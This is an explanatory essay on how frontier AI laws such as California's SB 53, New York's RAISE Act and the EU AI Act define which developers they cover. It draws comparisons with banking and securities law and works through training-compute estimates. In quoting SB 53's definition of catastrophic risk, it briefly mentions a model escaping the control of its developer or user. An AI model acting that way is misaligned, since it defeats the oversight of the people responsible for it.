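# Which AI developers should a frontier rule cover? Definitions by function, exemptions and the purpose of capability-based regulation

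## How a rule decides which AI developers it covers

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets obligations for such models. The laws' requirements look much alike. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks. The nine differ widely in which developers they cover.

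A few technical terms recur in the definitions. A foundation model is an AI model that has learned from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks; the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning is further training, usually much smaller in scale, that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model.

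### The parts of a rule's scope

Any rule of this kind is meant to prevent some harm or secure some good. A large part of the purpose of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is to reduce "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

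Nobody can directly measure the catastrophic risk a company poses, so the law needs a trigger, a condition that makes a developer subject to its duties. SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, points out that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, and that definitions with nested proxies are especially apt to drift away from their original purpose.

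Developers that meet a rule's trigger need not all have the same duties. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model it deploys and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain whistleblowers. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The law can therefore cover a firm only in part. For example, a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue must report incidents but does not have to write a safety framework.

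The last part is the exemptions, which release some actors from duties they would otherwise have. Knowing why any trigger leaves some cases uncovered helps distinguish exemptions from the other ways of escaping a rule.

### Why every line is in the wrong place for someone

In the standard account, from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), a rule is an entrenched generalization. Lawmakers start from a background justification, for example that only responsible drivers should drive. They pick a feature that usually goes with responsibility, such as age, and write the rule in terms of that feature, so that nobody under sixteen may drive. Because age is an imperfect guide to responsibility, the rule is over-inclusive, since it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and also under-inclusive, since it lets some reckless forty-year-olds drive. Even a rule that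 fits its justification perfectly when it is passed can later give the wrong result in circumstances that no one had imagined.

A compute trigger works the same way, with 10^26 operations in place of the sixteenth birthday. It covers a developer who wastes that much compute on a mediocre model but misses one who reaches dangerous capability with less.

The word "entrenched" matters as much as "generalization". A rule is a rule in Schauer's sense to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the wrong answer. If an official checks the background justification every time, and departs from the rule whenever the two disagree, the rule is only a rule of thumb and has no independent effect on the decision. Better drafting therefore could not eliminate the errors. A trigger with no errors would just restate the purpose ("whoever builds a dangerous model"), and somebody would then have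 to decide, firm by firm, who that was. In a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew says he holds that over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective, but that a case that goes wrong raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

A rule with known errors can be worth accepting because case-by-case judgment may produce more. Schauer compares a police officer whose orders are to ticket every driver above 55 miles per hour with one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can avoid the speed limit's mistakes, but she can also make mistakes in cases the limit gets right. A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases is better overall than one that makes ten, even if the six look silly. Rules also allocate power, since a fixed speed limit lets the legislature decide what counts as too fast, while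 the looser instruction leaves that decision to the officer.

Certainty and predictability, whose virtues Schauer calls often overstated, probably matter more for AI developers because of timing. *Legal Considerations* notes that a developer can estimate training compute before the training run but can generally measure a model's capabilities only afterwards. A duty meant to apply during development therefore needs a trigger that works before anyone knows what the model can do. Vague definitions also lead some firms to comply with rules that do not bind them and others to break rules without knowing it. The California Legislature addressed this in SB 53, which requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can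 verify the answer. LawAI similarly describes the aim as a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with the risk.

When a threshold is public, people can plan around it. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who ran a series of workshops on how to define frontier AI, cite the rule that American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect that strict duties tied to compute would push developers towards creative accounting of how much compute they had used.

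The history of SB 53 shows that calling a rule under-inclusive does little to settle whether it is a good one. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much heavier bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Part of his complaint, which CSIS quotes, was that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and also leaves out smaller models. SB 53's far lighter duties help reconcile the two decisions. If every trigger is under-inclusive, it is more useful to ask how much a rule misses, how heavy a burden it imposes, and how it compares with the alternatives.

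### Exemptions and gaps

An over-inclusive rule is usually easier to repair than an under-inclusive one. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems like a small liberty, but using the sign to turn away bears and pigs seems more like making a new rule, especially since the owner might have left other animals out on purpose. Schauer adds that this impression depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. An enforcer who thinks a frontier law is too broad can often decline to pursue a harmless case, but one who thinks it is too narrow usually cannot extend it. SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally in light of its purposes, but even a liberal construction cannot bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations above the law's 10^26 threshold.

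A developer just under that line may resemble the developers SB 53 covers, but it needs no exemption because the law's definition never included it. It might, for example, have used better methods to build a model as capable as a rival's that took twice the compute. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

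An exemption expressly releases an actor from a duty that would otherwise apply. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. Such a developer meets the act's conditions for coverage, but a separate clause exempts it.

A rule can cover the same firms whether it states a limit as an exemption or builds it into the definition. "Frontier developers, except those with revenue of $500 million or less" picks out the same firms as "frontier developers with revenue above $500 million". Schauer himself, in another article from 1991, held that adding an exception to a rule is no different from changing the rule. Finkelstein (2000) disagrees in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, arguing that some conditions properly stand outside the rules they qualify. Her main example is criminal law, where a legislature can make the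 absence of self-defence part of the definition of murder or treat self-defence as a separate defence. She argues that if this choice is only a matter of drafting, the presumption of innocence loses most of its content, because the legislature can decide what counts as the offence by rearranging the wording.

Schauer's view seems right about which firms end up bound, and calling the revenue line an exemption does not strengthen a critic's case against SB 53. But an exemption and a gap in coverage are different evidence of what lawmakers intended. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses an old legal maxim that one can infer the existence of a rule from the exceptions people make to it. An exemption suggests that lawmakers had the actor in mind and thought the rule would otherwise apply. A gap may be deliberate, as in California, or an oversight.

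Toner and Fist describe two ways to build a frontier rule. Lawmakers can start with a narrow trigger, such as a very high compute threshold, and add criteria that bring in more models. Or they can cover a wide range of companies and give them ways to exempt themselves. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act takes this second approach, exposing many companies to liability for copyright infringement but giving safe harbour to those that behave responsibly, for instance by taking down infringing material when notified. Under a broad rule, a firm that nobody foresaw is covered unless it shows that it should be exempt, while under a narrow one the regulator has to find the firm first.

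### Who a firm is and what it does

Triggers also differ in kind. A category-based definition covers the members of a named class, such as a legal form, a size band or a list of companies. A function-based definition covers whoever carries out a given activity, whatever the firm calls itself or its product. SB 53 combines them. "Frontier developer" is function-based: a hedge fund or a carmaker that trained a large enough foundation model would be one, without ever describing itself as an AI company. "Large frontier developer" adds a size band. A firm can cross that second line in either direction while doing exactly the same work, if its revenue rises or falls. (Counting affiliates' revenue closes off one obvious dodge, which is to do the training in a subsidiary with no income.)

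Function-based definitions are harder to escape by relabelling, but they can still leave gaps, depending on how the function is described. For example, "training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations" describes an activity by its quantity, so it excludes training that uses fewer operations, however capable the resulting model is.

Regulators must also choose whether a rule applies to models, developers, activities or uses. Suppose one company trains a foundation model and publishes the weights, a second company fine-tunes it on medical records, and a hospital uses the result to sort patients in its emergency room. A rule about uses covers the hospital. A rule about training covers the first company, and also the second if fine-tuning counts as training. A rule about models applies to any model with certain properties, whoever supplies it, so both companies might be responsible.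 A rule about developers covers the first company because of what sort of firm it is, and can then govern everything the firm builds, including models it never releases.

Most AI laws before SB 53 regulated the use of AI. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described SB 53 as unusual because it binds the developers of models instead of "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools with their customers. SB 1047 would have placed obligations on more of the supply chain, including operators of computing clusters and auditors. A single law often combines rules about models, developers and activities. SB 53's triggers are based on a model's compute and a developer's revenue, while some of its duties apply to activities, such as deploying a new model or using one internally.

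### What frontier laws are for

Whether a gap matters depends on the law's purpose, and frontier laws have several. The most prominent is preventing catastrophic harm. SB 53 aims to do this indirectly, by having large developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, which the state then enforces.

A second purpose is to inform the public and the government. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", which, according to its findings, should give the public grounds for trust and a way to hold companies to account, and give the government early warning of dangerous capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, adds that incident reports are worth collecting because regulators can learn from them about harms that no one had thought to list in advance. Toner and Fist considered government visibility the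 most promising place for regulation to start, ahead of mandatory testing or licences.

Model weights also need protection, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. CSIS found security measures in every scheme it compared except the one that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had proposed.

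Slowing AI development is harder to identify as a purpose of these rules. SB 53's findings do not mention it, and they begin by praising California's lead in AI innovation. Critics of SB 1047 said that it would stifle innovation, but that is a claim about the bill's effect rather than its purpose. An intent to slow development would be easier to infer from a law that required a licence before training, an idea that came up in Toner and Fist's workshops, because a regulator who can withhold a licence can delay the work.

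SB 53 also aims at "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is in tension with its other aims. Schauer's account allows for this tension because it separates the single justification behind a rule from the full range of things a decision-maker cares about. A line that leaves out a small but equally capable developer is under-inclusive if catastrophic risk is the only consideration, but it may be in the right place given everything the legislature wanted. Anyone who argues that an exemption defeats "the purpose" of a frontier law therefore has to specify which purpose they mean.

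The word "frontier" is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist note that it can mean the models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or all models above some level of risk, a group that only grows. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a year later another developer uses 6 × 10^25 to train a model that matches it on every test of weapons knowledge and hacking. Only the earlier model was ever at the frontier in the first sense, because the later one did not advance the field. Both are frontier models in the second sense. SB 53 binds the first developer but not the second. Defenders of that result can point to the novelty of the first model, the ease of identifying its developer in advance, or perhaps the second developer's smaller means, but none of these is a reason to think the second model is safer.

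## How banking, securities and platform laws define firms by what they do

Securities and banking regulators were dealing with firms just outside a legal definition decades before anyone wrote a law about AI models. The US Supreme Court reached opposite results in two such cases, forty years apart. It first held that a company nominally selling land was selling securities, and later that companies doing nearly everything a bank does were not legally banks.

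### Orange groves as securities

In the early 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of its Florida citrus groves to the public. The Securities Act of 1933 requires sellers to register securities before offering them, and Howey had registered nothing. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), buyers received a deed to the land, and most also signed a contract that gave a sister company full possession of it, generally for ten years. Of the 42 people who bought over a little more than two years, 31 took less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres. The plots had no fences, and the companies pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Most buyers lived outside Florida and lacked the skill and equipment to grow oranges, and many were guests at a hotel that Howey owned beside the groves.

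Two lower courts treated the deal as an ordinary sale of property with a management agreement attached. The Supreme Court read the documents together and found an "investment contract", one of the items on the act's list of securities. Congress had not defined that term, but state courts had long interpreted similar laws by looking past legal form to what they called economic reality. The Court drew its test from those decisions. Under it, people must invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits to come solely from the efforts of others. Someone who owns a row of 48 orange trees can meet this test, just as a shareholder can.

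Justice Frankfurter wrote in dissent that Howey's contracts were not made evasive by the chance that other sellers might use such contracts to evade the act. He doubted that Congress meant to cover every innocent transaction because someone could abuse its form. The majority held that even an honest mistake about the law did not excuse a failure to register. A seller may therefore not learn that it was covered until the regulator sues, which is a drawback of the test. The Court has accepted that drawback. In 1990 it said, as quoted in a later Justice Department brief, that Congress set out to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called".

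### The nonbank banks

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 lets the Federal Reserve regulate any company that controls a bank, and it restricts the other businesses such a company may own. The Act's reach therefore depends on the definition of "bank", which Congress has written four times. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986) sets out the first three definitions, and the current Act contains the fourth.

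| Year | What counted as a bank | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company | It covered industrial banks that offered only limited chequing services |
| 1966 | An institution taking deposits that customers have a legal right to withdraw on demand | It covered institutions that made no commercial loans |
| 1970 | An institution that takes such deposits and also makes commercial loans | Firms escaped by avoiding either half |
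| 1987 | Any federally insured bank, or an institution that takes deposits withdrawable by cheque and makes commercial loans | Several exceptions remained |

The 1956 definition classified firms by their charters, but the next two used their activities instead. Congress made both changes to exempt firms it considered harmless. The Federal Reserve had seen no policy reason to cover industrial banks, and the law was meant to prevent the concentration of commercial credit, so it had little relevance to institutions that made no commercial loans.

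A firm that failed either of the 1970 definition's two conditions was not a bank. Some institutions offered NOW accounts, which work like chequing accounts except that the institution can demand notice before a withdrawal, though it seldom does. Their customers could in practice withdraw money whenever they liked but had no *legal right* to do so. Other institutions offered ordinary chequing accounts but supplied credit to businesses only by buying money market instruments, such as companies' short-term debt.

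A company could also buy a working bank and remove one of the two activities by selling off either the bank's commercial loans or its demand deposits. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, a small number of firms did this after the Federal Reserve let the conglomerate Gulf and Western acquire a nonbank bank and keep all its other businesses.

In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by regulation. It expanded the first condition to include deposits payable on demand "as a matter of practice", and the second to include purchases of money market instruments. It argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage over regulated competitors, undermined the separation of banking from commerce, and let banking groups cross state lines without permission.

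The Court struck down the regulation without dissent. It agreed that NOW accounts generally serve the same purpose as chequing accounts, and that there were good arguments for regulating the functional equivalents of banks. But Congress had specified particular transactions instead, and the Court held that the Federal Reserve had "no power to correct flaws that it perceives in the statute". The Federal Reserve also relied on its express authority to prevent evasions of the act, but the Court replied that this authority applied only within the boundaries Congress had set.

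The wording of the two statutes probably explains most of the difference between the cases. State judges had already given the loose term "investment contract" a functional meaning, whereas "legal right to withdraw on demand" left little to interpret. A definition that describes an activity, as the 1970 one did, can therefore be about as easy to escape as one based on a label.

Congress closed the loophole with the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987. The Act's new wording on cheques covered NOW accounts. More broadly, its definition now included any bank with federal deposit insurance, whatever its mix of business, unless an exception applied. This was harder to escape because insurance is valuable to a firm that wants the public's deposits. Existing nonbank banks could continue under restrictions. A year later the Senate Banking Committee (1988) complained to the Federal Reserve's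 chairman, Alan Greenspan, that these banks were trying to get the restrictions loosened through administrative "interpretation".

Industrial loan companies kept an exemption from the act. A few states charter these banks, which have the same powers as commercial banks or slightly fewer. *A bank by any other name*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that they are exempt if, among other conditions, they take no demand deposits once their assets exceed $100 million. Congress wrote this exemption on purpose, unlike the gap in the definition that the nonbank banks had found. Wal-Mart tried to use the exemption when it applied for federal insurance for an industrial loan company in Utah, but it abandoned the attempt amid controversy.

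### Rules for an activity and rules for a whole firm

Banks now compete with technology companies that offer payments and loans, and many banks want the same rules to apply to everyone, under the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". *Regulating fintech* (Restoy, 2021), a speech to a working group of the European Parliament, traces the idea to banks' complaints that technology firms were regulated more lightly. Some regulators took up the slogan because they wanted to stop unlicensed firms from doing regulated business.

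Fernando Restoy, who chaired the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, thought the slogan was mostly wrong. Three companies could make identical business loans, one from its own capital, one with money borrowed on the markets and one with the public's deposits. The danger to the financial system would differ, because depositors may all want their money back while the loans still have years to run. Restoy thought activity-based rules suited consumer protection and preventing money laundering, where he saw no reason to treat providers differently. He thought financial stability and competition needed entity-based rules, which apply to the firm or group as a whole.

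Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, made the distinction more exact. An activity-based measure, such as a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the borrower's income, constrains one activity regardless of what else the firm does. An entity-based measure constrains a combination of activities, as a capital requirement does when it compares how a bank funds itself with the riskiness of its lending. Activity-based measures work better when the danger is that an activity such as payments will be interrupted, and regulators can make that activity safe on its own. Entity-based measures work better when the danger is the failure of a firm that combines several activities.

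On this view, the slogan leaves out the question of which kind of risk is at stake. Borio and colleagues also reject the common assumption that activity-based rules must treat competitors equally. If one company handles most of a country's payments, a rule meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for that company than for a small rival doing the same thing.

This debate is about what a rule restricts, which is separate from how the rule determines which firms it covers. The Bank Holding Company Act identifies banks largely by their activities, then restricts the whole corporate group that owns them. California's SB 53 is similar on a smaller scale, because a company that trains a large enough model also takes on duties to whistleblowers.

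Activity-based regulation also needs an authority that can impose it. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators, moved away from designating firms as systemically important and towards regulating activities. But it can only recommend activity-based rules to its member agencies. When the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* reviewed the shift, the council had made one such recommendation, in 2012, on money market funds.

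### Goodhart's boundary problem

Strict rules tend to push business outside the regulated area, wherever regulators draw the line. Goodhart (2008) named this effect in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*. An effective rule stops firms from doing something they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their profits. Customers and capital then move to firms outside the line that can offer better terms, and regulated firms set up associated businesses there too. Banks did this before 2007 with investment vehicles kept off their balance sheets.

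An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* develops the argument and adds a second stage, in which the money flows back during a crisis. Frightened creditors withdraw it from unprotected firms, which then have to sell assets at whatever price they can get, so the line between protected and unprotected firms can make the crisis worse. The appendix allows for exceptions, because some rules raise profits by making customers trust the product more or by keeping out competitors.

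In Britain, "fringe banks" financed much of a property boom, partly because they were outside the controls on the main banks. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, they collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979.

Regulating every financial firm, or none, would remove most of the problem, but the appendix treats both as infeasible. It proposes that supervisors identify the firms whose failure would seriously disrupt an important market and let them choose between shrinking and being regulated. Firms would then cluster just below the size limit. In finance that can be a good result, because the purpose is to keep unregulated firms small enough to fail safely. Supervisors can even welcome business moving elsewhere. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf,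 the large London office development, because the loans were on someone else's books.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Union applied a functional definition to an AI product when the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA, which lawmakers drafted before ChatGPT existed, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives these services until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo a yearly outside audit and open data to vetted researchers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that violations can bring fines of up to 6% of global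 revenue.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. In reasoning quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers users' prompts, "including by searching the web". OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function alone, more than three times the threshold.

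The alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform, the DSA's category for services such as social networks. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two, because its custom applications and lasting conversations resemble a platform's. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out a drawback of the platform label. Platform law shields companies from liability for content that their users upload, so applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's material. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is.

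It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In Stan's example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that coverage could be wider, because the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which arguably include the chat function. However, Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, objects that the strictest duties do not cover the chatbot's own risks, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*.

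Even the user count can be disputed. The operator of the video site Stripchat reported about 31 million users after discounting visitors who looked at only one page. The Commission rejected the discount and counted about 62 million. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the EU's General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission may reject a company's figures if it gives sufficient reasons, although no official counting method exists.

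The designation shows that a functional definition can cover a technology its drafters had not seen. But it does little to serve the purposes of a frontier law, because web search and a large audience are poor indicators of whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A far more capable model would not meet this definition of a very large search engine if it had no search function or only ten million European users.

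### How far these lessons carry over to AI developers

The nonbank banks escaped because the activity they gave up was worth less to them than staying outside the law. The same comparison is useful for AI. OpenAI could probably leave the DSA's search category by removing web search from ChatGPT, but it would lose a feature that well over 100 million Europeans use. A developer can stay below 10^26 operations by training with less compute, but it sacrifices capability as long as more compute produces a better model. That changes if better methods, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), give it similar capability with much less compute. Such a developer might fall outside the law without trying to, whereas the nonbank banks had to arrange their business with some care.

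*Dimension* also bears on who can update an outdated definition. Three years passed between the Federal Reserve's regulation and the act of Congress that replaced it, which would be a long delay in AI. SB 53 leaves California in a similar position, since the state department that reviews the act's definitions can only recommend changes. The Federal Reserve lost because Congress had not given it the power to update the definition, so the decision does not prevent a legislature from giving an agency that power.

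A test like *Howey*'s would be hard to evade, but it suits some duties better than others. Judges could examine Howey's contracts because the company had already written them and sold the land. A comparable test for AI, such as whether a model gives expert-level help with weapons, could work for duties that begin at release but not for duties that apply before training is finished.

The banking argument for entity-based rules applies only partly to AI developers. It rests on banks' use of short-term deposits to fund long-term loans, and an AI developer's balance sheet does not endanger the public in that way. Anyone proposing entity-based rules for AI developers therefore has to identify a different company-wide risk. Plausible candidates include weak security around all of a developer's models and its use of unreleased models in its own research.

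Goodhart's first stage, in which regulation pushes business to firms outside the rule, should apply to AI wherever the duties are burdensome enough to matter. SB 53's duties are light and probably push little business away. People with harmful aims could also move to a model that the law exempts. The second stage, in which money rushes back to protected firms, has no obvious counterpart in AI, and neither does the relief over Canary Wharf. A small bank's failure usually does limited damage, and a foreign bank's losses may stay abroad, but a small or foreign developer's model could help someone carry out an attack just as well as an equally capable model from a large domestic developer.

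## Definitions based on training compute

Three American states have frontier AI laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The number comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. According to *Legal Considerations*, it was only a placeholder, meant to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use its threshold.

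### The line in the three states

California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output". The usual meaning of the term doesn't include the last condition. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how they score) or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define both terms the same way.

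In California and New York, coverage can begin as soon as training starts. The definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day, months before the total reaches 10^26.

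Illinois shortened this to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and left out the reference to intent. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical", and courts will probably read them that way. Still, a company that abandoned a large training run halfway could argue in Illinois that it never began training a frontier model, because no model passed the compute threshold.

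Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois, where most duties start a year later.

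### The two lines in the European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower training compute threshold for general-purpose AI models and a higher one for those with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, in the passage quoted in an April working paper by the European Commission (2025). In July, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a threshold for training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model meets the guidelines' criterion if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

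The April draft had put this line at 10^22 and treated it as a rebuttable presumption. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version has a higher, "indicative" threshold. Training compute is now evidence about whether a model fits the Act's definition, but it does not settle the question. A speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 operations, for example, produces language but does one narrow job, so its provider can argue that it lacks the necessary generality. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees should expect to have to explain why.

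The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 operations, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In that notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model still counts as one with systemic risk.

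The state laws have no provision for such an argument, and they give no agency a power like the Commission's to designate a model below the threshold. *Legal Considerations* explains that passing the EU's 10^25 threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to count as posing systemic risk, while passing the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order was both sufficient and necessary for a model to be covered. The states' threshold works the same way as the order's for general-purpose models.

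### Estimating one model's compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of an ordinary language model as six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more.

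The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

| Law | Compute line | Status of a model like Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23, plus type of output | Over the line by a factor of 380 |
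| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |

Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to bring a model of this size over the American threshold. A model with one billion parameters reaches the much lower threshold of 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* likewise relates this lower threshold to a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data.

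Another way to estimate training compute is to start from the chips used. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this the hardware-based method and the formula above the parameter-based method. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform just under 10^15 operations per second, and Meta achieved around 40% of that. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, some 16% more than the first method. The difference doesn't affect Llama's legal status, but a 16% error could decide the status of a model that one method put at 9 × 10^25.

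The Joint Research Centre's report also warns that training compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 with the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 with all of them. The first figure is correct and falls well below the EU's systemic-risk line, but someone who mistakenly counted every parameter would place the model well above it.

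### What counts as training

These estimates cover one large training run. Developers now also use a lot of compute before and after that run, and some laws are clearer than others about which of it counts.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often use an existing model to write training text for a new one. PPC Land reports that the EU's total includes the compute for generating such data, along with pre-training (the first, largest stage of training) and fine-tuning. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to generate text and 9 × 10^25 to train a model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of the "original training run", which would leave the model below the state's threshold.

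Even the EU's approach has trouble with data produced by other models. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, told the Commission that web pages increasingly contain the output of language models, so anyone who collects text from the internet also collects the results of other companies' computing. It asked whether that computing should count towards the new model. It raised the same problem about distillation, since the compute that trained the teacher does not appear in the student's own total. Counting this compute fairly would be hard, because a developer cannot know how much computing went into a web page, and adding a teacher's full training compute to every student would put some very small models over the threshold.

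All three state laws count reinforcement learning, but it isn't obvious how much of it they count. A model uses about two operations per parameter per token to generate an attempt, and about six to learn from it. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten, generating all ten takes about 20 operations for every six used for learning. A developer that applies the standard formula only to the tokens the model learned from would therefore miss more than three quarters of the work. The natural reading of "computing for … reinforcement learning" includes generating the attempts, because the method cannot work without them.

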